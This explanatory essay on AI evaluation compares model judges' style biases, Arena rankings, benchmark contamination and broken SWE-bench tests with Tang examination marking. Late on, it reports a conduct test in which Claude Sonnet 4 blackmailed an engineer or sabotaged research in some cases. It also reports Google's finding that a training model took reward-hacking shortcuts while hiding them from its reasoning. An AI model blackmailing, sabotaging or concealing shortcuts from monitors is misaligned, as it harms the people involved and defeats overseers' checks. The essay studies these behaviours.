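The model so far assumes that examiners mark without error. Su Shi defended verse partly because they could mark it more accurately than essays, and this can matter a good deal. One measure of consistency is the correlation between the marks that two examiners give the same papers independently. The score's correlation with ability is what it would be under perfect marking, multiplied by the square root of that figure. With invented numbers again:

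| Paper | Correlation with ability under perfect marking | Correlation between two examiners | Actual correlation with ability | Average ability of the top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, one examiner | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| Policy essay, one examiner | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| Policy essay, average of two examiners | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.46 |

With one examiner, the poem selects slightly abler men, although the essay is much closer to what the court wants to know. With two, the essay does better, because the examiners' independent errors partly cancel out. Adding more examiners would bring the essay's correlation closer to 0.80, but could never raise the poem's above 0.55. A court can therefore make marking more consistent by having more examiners read a thousand essays, but this cannot correct a test of the wrong thing. The Tang rule of 737 provided a second reading only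 for successful papers, so it could not help a good essay that the first examiner had wrongly failed.

The effect on what candidates study is a reason against relying on the poem. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks that compete with it become harder to measure. Examiners who cannot mark essays reliably will be tempted to rely on the poem, but if verse and government compete for candidates' time, that is also when a large reward for verse draws the most study away from government. A court that only wanted to find able men could reasonably choose the poem in the first row, but one that also wanted them to know something about taxes when they arrived might prefer the essay, even with a single unreliable examiner.

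## Do judges of AI answers reward style over substance?

Many of the questions people ask an AI system have no single right answer. To compare systems on such questions, researchers show two answers to a judge, either a person or another AI model (a "model judge"), who picks the better one. Like a Tang examiner choosing between two correct poems, the judge has to rely on taste, and companies that know the judge's taste can tailor their systems' answers to it. Some tricks that worked on earlier model judges, such as padding an answer, no longer work on those of 2026, but tone still affects their choices strongly.

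### How votes become a ranking

The best-known contest of this kind is Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two randomly chosen anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the answer they prefer. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reported more than 240,000 votes from the contest's first months. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) compares Arena's scores to chess ratings and notes that people now use them to judge billions of dollars of investment.

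The Arena turns votes into scores with a statistical model called Bradley–Terry, as Singh, Nan and colleagues describe. It gives each AI model a strength, and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. On the chess scale, the gap between two scores is 400 times the logarithm (base 10) of those odds. Suppose visitors have compared A with B and B with C, a hundred times each:

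| Pair | Votes | Odds | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 | 1.5 | 70 |
| B against C | 75 to 25 | 3 | 191 |
| A against C | none yet | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 261 |

If C's score is 1,000, B's is 1,191 and A's is 1,261. A and C have never been compared directly, but the scores predict that A would win 82 per cent of the time. The method can therefore rank many models without comparing every pair.

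It also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. If some visitors want working code and others want a friendly chat, the score mixes their preferences in proportion to how many votes each group casts. A vote for a well-presented wrong answer counts as much as a vote for a correct one.

### What model judges respond to now

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave seven model judges pairs of answers, one of them labelled as better, and then made changes that should not have affected the verdict. Two of the judges had also been used in a 2024 study of judge biases. The other five were 2026 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each change reversed, minus the percentage that changed when the researchers resent the same prompt.

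| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

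The order of the answers hardly affects the newer judges, and they penalize padding, which earlier judges rewarded. Tone still affects them as much as it affected earlier judges. When the better answer was cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, its share of the 2026 judges' verdicts fell by 55 to 77 percentage points.

These effects are large, but they are weaker evidence of style beating substance than they seem. In the tests of tone and padding, both answers reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. One of the worse answers concluded that "the pen's a dollar, dude". An angry rewrite of a better one began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" A judge that prefers the slang to the anger is choosing between two unsuitable tones. The model that wrote the emotional versions may also have made them less clear.

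Rejecting an invented citation may be good sense too. One of them had Nelson Mandela commenting on a bird leaving its nest.

Lukassen and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to measuring substance, using answers with nonsensical reasoning but correct conclusions. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the nonsense in about 35% of cases, compared with 2% to 10% for the 2026 judges. However, some of the nonsense was obvious, such as references to unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale, so the test doesn't show whether these judges would catch a subtle mistake.

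Cheaper judges may bring back old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. An ordinary 2026 judge costs about 37 times as much. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 8 to 24 per cent of these models' verdicts, although asking in both orders and averaging the results removes the effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional style cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent.

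The typed models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts as the ordinary judges of 2026. Adding a second model judge therefore helps less than adding a second examiner whose errors are independent of the first's.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effect of formatting, which Lukassen and colleagues did not examine, on five judges released in 2024 and 2025. The two answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. An unbiased judge should have called a tie. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose markdown 73 to 97 per cent of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53 per cent of the time. Two human readers chose it 57 per cent of the time, but the human sample is so small that they may have had no real preference.

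The same judges disagreed about length. When one answer was nearly three times as long but added nothing, Meta's Llama 3.3 and two of Google's Gemini models tended to prefer it. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer. When the shorter answer was missing its ending, all five chose the complete one at least 88 per cent of the time, so even the judges that preferred longer answers could recognise when an answer was incomplete.

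Both human and model judges can reward style over substance. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and model judges, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* reported that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how good the judged models were. In 2024, researchers got high scores from model judges by giving the same irrelevant answer to every question.

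### Taking style out of the score

Researchers began correcting for style in 2024. In a test called AlpacaEval, a model judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. A version introduced that year estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

The Arena corrected for markdown as well as length. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The ranking changed when they controlled for both.

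An adjustment of this kind adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, it looks like this:

log odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + b × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

Here each strength is on a logarithmic scale, and b is the effect of length on votes. The researchers can estimate b because the same model writes longer answers to some questions than to others. Suppose A's answers are usually longer than B's, and this difference alone multiplies A's odds by an estimated 1.5. A's odds of beating B in the earlier example were 1.5, so adjusting for length makes the odds even and removes A's 70-point lead.

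But A's answers may be longer because they include a step that B leaves out. A visitor who voted for A because of that step rewarded substance, but in the regression, that vote counts only as a win for the longer answer. If such votes produced half of the apparent effect of length (on the logarithmic scale), the adjustment would wrongly remove 35 of A's 70 points.

The adjustment also doesn't remove the effect of any style feature that the researchers did not measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that newer models on the Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may accompany a better answer. An experiment like Soumik's avoids this problem by changing the formatting but not the content, but somebody has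 to write the matched pairs, while the Arena can adjust votes it already has.

There is also a good argument against adjusting scores for style at all, because an adjusted score gives a model no credit for using a list where one helps the reader. Li and colleagues themselves accept that how a model says something is part of what people prefer. Someone who asks how to change a tyre is better served by numbered steps than by the same words in one block, just as the Tang court was better served by an edict that read well.

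Whether to adjust the votes for style therefore depends on what they are meant to measure. The raw votes may be the better guide for a company choosing an assistant that its customers will enjoy using. But even the adjusted votes are a poor guide for a hospital that wants to know which model gives sound advice, because most voters can't check the advice.

### Competing for votes

Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena score for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. The score came from an experimental chat version that gave long, chatty answers with plenty of emoji, but Meta had released a different version to the public. The Arena's organisers said that Meta should have made this clearer, and the public version ranked far lower when they added it. The votes reflected what voters preferred, but they were misleading about the model that people could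 download.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, criticized the Arena more broadly for letting some companies test several versions of a model in private and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when no version is better than the others. If all 27 versions were equally good and their measured scores differed only through random error, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and new votes after the release would correct it. Meta's versions presumably did differ, so the company could also have learned from private testing which style voters liked, and new votes would not remove that advantage.

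*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that companies had unequal access to the Arena's data. Google had received an estimated 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. The paper estimated that even limited extra Arena data could more than double a model's score on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena-style questions. Singh and colleagues concluded that companies were fitting their models to the Arena more than improving them in general. The ArenaHard gain fits that conclusion, but it does not show how much the models improved on other kinds of questions.

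In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked its critics, said it planned improvements, and defended its aim of evaluating models through real-world use. Singh and colleagues accept that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if done right. A defender of private testing could add that finding out what users like before a release is ordinary product development. This is a fair defence of the testing, but it does not justify publishing only the best result.

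### Can AI models write and judge regulated verse?

Regulated verse is useful for testing AI models as judges because a program can check much of its form, as an examiner could with a rhyme dictionary, while its quality is a matter of taste. Computers have been writing it for years, but according to *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), the early rule-based programs could not combine correct tones and rhymes with natural meaning.

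*Jiuge-Tuiqiao* (2026) describes a system built to write classical Chinese poetry. Its developers gave it 80 requests for poems in four forms and checked the results automatically.

| Form | Lines with correct tones | Whole poems with correct tones | Correct rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quatrain, five syllables a line | 96% | 65% | 100% |
| Quatrain, seven syllables a line | 91% | 50% | 100% |
| Eight lines, five or seven syllables | at least 91% | 15–25% | 100% |

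If 9 per cent of lines were faulty and the faults fell at random, nearly half of the eight-line poems would have had no faulty line. Many poems must therefore have failed by breaking the rules that join lines and couplets. The system usually wrote a line that was correct on its own, but it often did not fit the line before it.

For comparison, 61 per cent of the Tang examination poems in Yun's set followed the tonal pattern, though Yun may have allowed more or fewer exceptions than this program did.

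Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with exceptions in *CCiV*, which tested 17 general models on *ci*, Song lyrics written to fixed tune patterns with lines of unequal length. Given only the name of the tune and a theme, the best model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72b, matched the standard line lengths in 62 per cent of its poems. The figure rose to 80 per cent when the researchers also accepted historical variants of each tune, so almost half of the model's apparent errors were forms that Song poets had used.

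Zhao and colleagues conclude that tones are much harder for models than line lengths, but this result is partly due to their scoring. A poem with the wrong line lengths got zero for its tones, so a model's average for tones could not exceed its average for line lengths. Among Qwen2.5-72b's poems with acceptable line lengths, about 95 per cent of the tones were right. That figure is also doubtful for Song verse, because the researchers took the tones from a modern rhyme standard based on Mandarin, which has lost the entering tone.

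Giving a model the exact pattern can help a lot. Qwen-max, another Alibaba model, went from 39 to 79 per cent correct line lengths when the prompt included the template, but several smaller models got worse. *PoeTone* (2025) used training to improve three models' adherence to the rules of Song lyrics by up to 5.88 per cent, partly by generating several drafts and keeping the best. The models in *CCiV* date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better.

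Zhao and colleagues had AI models judge the quality of poems by four models. Of the four, Qwen-max followed the rules best, but DeepSeek-R1 got the highest marks for content and beauty. However, a study of Tang-style verse gives reason to distrust AI judges.

For *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), Ma, Yao and Haensch had six small open models write 15,000 poems in Tang forms. Each model then scored all the poems from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including tone and rhyme. Human experts used the same criteria to score 50 poems from each of the three models with the highest marks.

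The model judges had rated Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek about equally. The experts gave Qwen an average of 4.53, Gemma 3.76 and DeepSeek 3.72. On the rules of verse, Qwen got 4.46 and Gemma 1.72. Gemma often wrote a seven-syllable quatrain when the prompt asked for eight lines of five syllables, and one of its poems about a lost hero ends a Chinese line with the English word "blown". When asked for a poem, DeepSeek once wrote a prose commentary on a famous poem by Li Bai.

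Ma and colleagues measured agreement between experts and model judges with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the poems in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Criterion | Agreement on all 150 poems | Agreement on Gemma's 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and rhyme | 0.20 | −0.18 (no clear relation) |
| Theme | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Emotion | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Imagery and structure | 0.10 (no clear relation) | 0.11 (no clear relation) |
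| Language | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The model judges correctly assessed whether Gemma had written about the right subject, but failed to detect that it had broken the rules of tone and rhyme. Yet they agreed with one another more closely on tone and rhyme than on any other criterion. Ma and colleagues call this an echo chamber and suggest that the models miss the same errors because they were trained on similar data.

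Tang critics made the opposite complaint, that examiners cared too much about tonal faults. These judges let faults pass in poems with enough images like moonlight and falling petals. Both groups may have rewarded the surface of a poem, but an examiner who counted syllables would have rejected Gemma's quatrains.

The experts' scores also have weaknesses. Only two experts scored the poems, one of them an author of the study, and a single expert rated each poem, so we don't know how much a second expert's scores would have differed. For Qwen's poems, the model judges' scores showed no clear relation to the experts' on any criterion, but the experts gave nearly all of those poems high marks, so a relation would have been hard to detect. The finding about Gemma is more secure because anyone can count the syllables in a line or spot an English word.

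Model judges may also recognise famous verse more easily than they analyse it. *Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that models did 20 to 50 per cent worse on reading tasks when the poems were newly written instead of historical, while human experts did about equally well on both.

Other evidence is more favourable to model judges. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) tested models on 90 poems from good, medium and bad groups. The models ranked the poems more accurately than untrained readers did, and performed much better when they saw 15 poems at a time instead of all 90. However, sorting good poems from bad ones is easier than finding a wrong tone in the fourth syllable, and the models were compared with untrained readers, who might also have missed that error.

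## Do AI benchmark scores track the ability they are named for?

A program can mark a benchmark that has an answer key without any judgement of taste. It compares each answer with the key, or runs the code that a model has written, so anyone who repeats the marking gets the same score. Su Shi valued verse for the same consistency, but a test of "reasoning" can be marked consistently and still not measure reasoning. Researchers have found serious faults in well-known benchmarks of this kind, but also gains in ability too large for those faults to explain.

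### What benchmark makers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They used keywords and an AI model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts read those that remained. The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what a model had to do, how it was scored and what the paper claimed. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model answers school word problems, and its answers must match the key exactly.

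| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Authors define what they are measuring | 78% |
| At least part of the score depends on an exact match | 81% |
| Authors give some evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Authors compare the test with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Authors use error margins or statistical tests to compare models | 16% |
| Benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

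Nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so two benchmarks with the same name might measure different things. Many authors also used whatever questions were easiest to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not show how well a model calculates with harder ones.

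These figures describe what authors wrote, and a benchmark can work well even if nobody has shown that it does. The experts also found some of the questions hard to answer. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore rough, but many authors clearly published a score without much evidence of what it measured.

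### Clues in the questions

A model can get the right answers for the wrong reason. Researchers used one well-known kind of test to find out whether models could draw conclusions from what they read. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves the matter open.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program to choose the label after reading only the second sentence of each pair. It often chose correctly, even though the right label depends on the first sentence too.

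The program had learned the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. A crowd worker who needed a false second sentence wrote that she was *not* taking money for any of her sticks. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, so the word became a clue that the label was "false". For a sentence that might or might not be true, the worker wrote that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family. Other workers often added a purpose in the same way.

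*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that two programs of this kind correctly labelled 64 and 72 per cent of pairs from the same collection, where guessing would get about a third right. Test sentences written by AI models contain clues too. Programs trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human-written ones, so the models may have writing patterns in common that people don't share. This matters because 31 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included questions written by AI.

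Researchers can reduce the problem by giving less weight in training to pairs that a program can label confidently from one sentence alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tested a version of this remedy. Accuracy on the standard test was only 0.2 percentage points lower without it. But the standard score is a poor way to judge the remedy, because a model that stops using the clues cannot gain much on a test that still contains them.

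A good score was therefore not enough to show that a model had understood how the sentences were related, although none of this proves that a particular model relied on clues. To find out whether one did, researchers have to test it on pairs in which the clues are missing or misleading.

### Fixing real software

Software benchmarks can use real work instead of invented sentences. SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on twelve open-source projects written in Python. Each task is based on a problem that somebody reported and a programmer fixed by changing the code. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch. The patch must then pass two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set checks that the patch solves the problem, and the other checks that everything else still works.

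In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used it widely to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or flaws in the benchmark.

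At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular solution | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the report never mentions. |
| Tests check for something nobody asked for | 18.8% | The original patch solved three problems, and the model sees the report of only one. |
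| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. That is 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500 if all the others were sound, which is still well above the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated earlier. If all 82 could be solved only with prior exposure to the tests, a model without it could score at most 83.6 per cent, and the best models had nearly reached that.

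GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involved Django, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the report did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from around version 4.1. Knowing Django's history is useful to a programmer, but the model was supposed to be working on the code before anyone had added the setting, and its training data included what happened later.

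This is an example of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. To look for more, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original patch or the exact wording of the report for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification code.

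These tests show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. The rise from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent is 30 problems, about as many as the 31 nearly impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved. Contamination could therefore explain the whole rise, although earlier models may have solved some of the same 31.

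OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. When it later examined this benchmark, the best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27 per cent of the problems broken, and a review by engineers found 34 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

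If all the broken problems had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70 per cent. The model that scored 80.3 must have passed at least a third of them. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements. The engineers also found that 9 per cent of all the problems had tests so lenient that they let incomplete patches through. The score therefore contains errors in both directions, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct it.

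### Would a programmer accept the patch?

Code can also pass good tests and be unfit to use. In early 2026, researchers asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 patches that five AI models had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models were released between 2024 and late 2025, and all but a few of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

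The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68 per cent of them, although all 47 had been accepted into the project at the time. The researchers treated this rate as a score of 100, so a model scored 50 if maintainers would accept its patches for 34 per cent of the problems.

By this measure, the models scored an average of 24 points lower than on the automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed. Some patches did not solve the problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and the newer Claude models did better on this than the older ones.

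The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A human contributor usually gets comments and can revise the patch, while each model had one attempt. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The result is better evidence of how much work a passing patch saves its user than of the best code a model could write.

The automatic scores also rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, though the margin of error is wide. If the difference is real, the benchmark overstates progress as well as the level of ability. But when the researchers counted only models that had been the best at the time of their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

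The maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI examined the problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely.

### Training to pass

Contamination usually happens by accident, when companies train models on large amounts of public text. A company can also deliberately train a model on cases like those in a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects results on a test of conduct. The test puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, acted wrongly in 22 per cent of cases.

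The researchers then trained copies of it on different material. Tokens, the unit in the table, are words or parts of words.

| Training material | Tokens | Wrongdoing on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI does right | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
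| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the test alone. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of the models' behaviour in other situations, where training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, although its training material looked much less like the test.

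Two of Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differed in other ways, so the experiment with copies of Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. The quality of the answers also mattered. An AI model had rewritten them to agree with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of wrongdoing on the test was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. The experiment tested conduct rather than skill, so it does not show that teaching reasons would carry over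 equally well in mathematics or programming.

Researchers can sometimes tell how a model passed a test by reading its written reasoning, as OpenAI did in the `edit_only` case. Google found that training can weaken this check. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for earning the reward without doing the task properly also affected what the model wrote while reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

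During training, features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who counted only those words would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, 11 of them unmentioned, became 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

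In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since a model may learn more of them as training goes on.

### Gains that the faults cannot explain

A faulty benchmark can still measure real progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, where 30 per cent of the problems were broken, scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The broken problems would exaggerate this progress most if the early model failed all of them and the later model passed them all. In that case, the early model solved a third of the sound problems (23.3 points out of 70) and the later one solved 72 per cent (50.3 out of 70), so success on sound problems still more than doubled. Contamination could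 have contributed to that, but when OpenAI looked for it in SWE-Bench Pro, no model could reproduce a complete original patch word for word.

A difference of two or three points between rival models is another matter, because a few broken problems could easily produce or reverse it.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the work that people pay for. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other strong models. Presentation may influence people's judgments of finished projects, as it influences votes on the Arena, but it could hardly account for the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent. Even the best agent still fell short of the professional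 in most projects.

AI has also solved long-open mathematical problems. No model could have memorised the proofs, because none existed. These successes show what the best systems can do, but measuring how often they succeed still requires a benchmark.

### Work without an answer key

Progress is easier in mathematics and programming because a program can check the result. Companies can therefore train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the successful ones. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research question.

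The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is how long a task takes people. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's original results, time horizons grew exponentially. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

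Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

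Time horizons also look shorter in companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons based on benchmark scores with horizons based on data from inside OpenAI and Google. Each horizon was the length of task at which a system succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The method may explain part of this gap, because Naam derived the benchmark-based horizons from another index of AI capability. Real tasks are also messier, and employees may give agents different kinds of work from the tasks in METR's collection. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that someone can safely hand over.

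OpenAI's own reports contain evidence for both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge how useful the agents were for either kind of task.

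In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. That is good evidence of a gap, but one round of trials cannot show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials with newer systems.

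The Remote Labor Index, in which people judge the finished projects, suggests that progress extends beyond work that a program can check. But in a freelance project, the client has already decided what needs to be done. METR's results suggest that models are still poor at deciding this on their own, as a researcher must.
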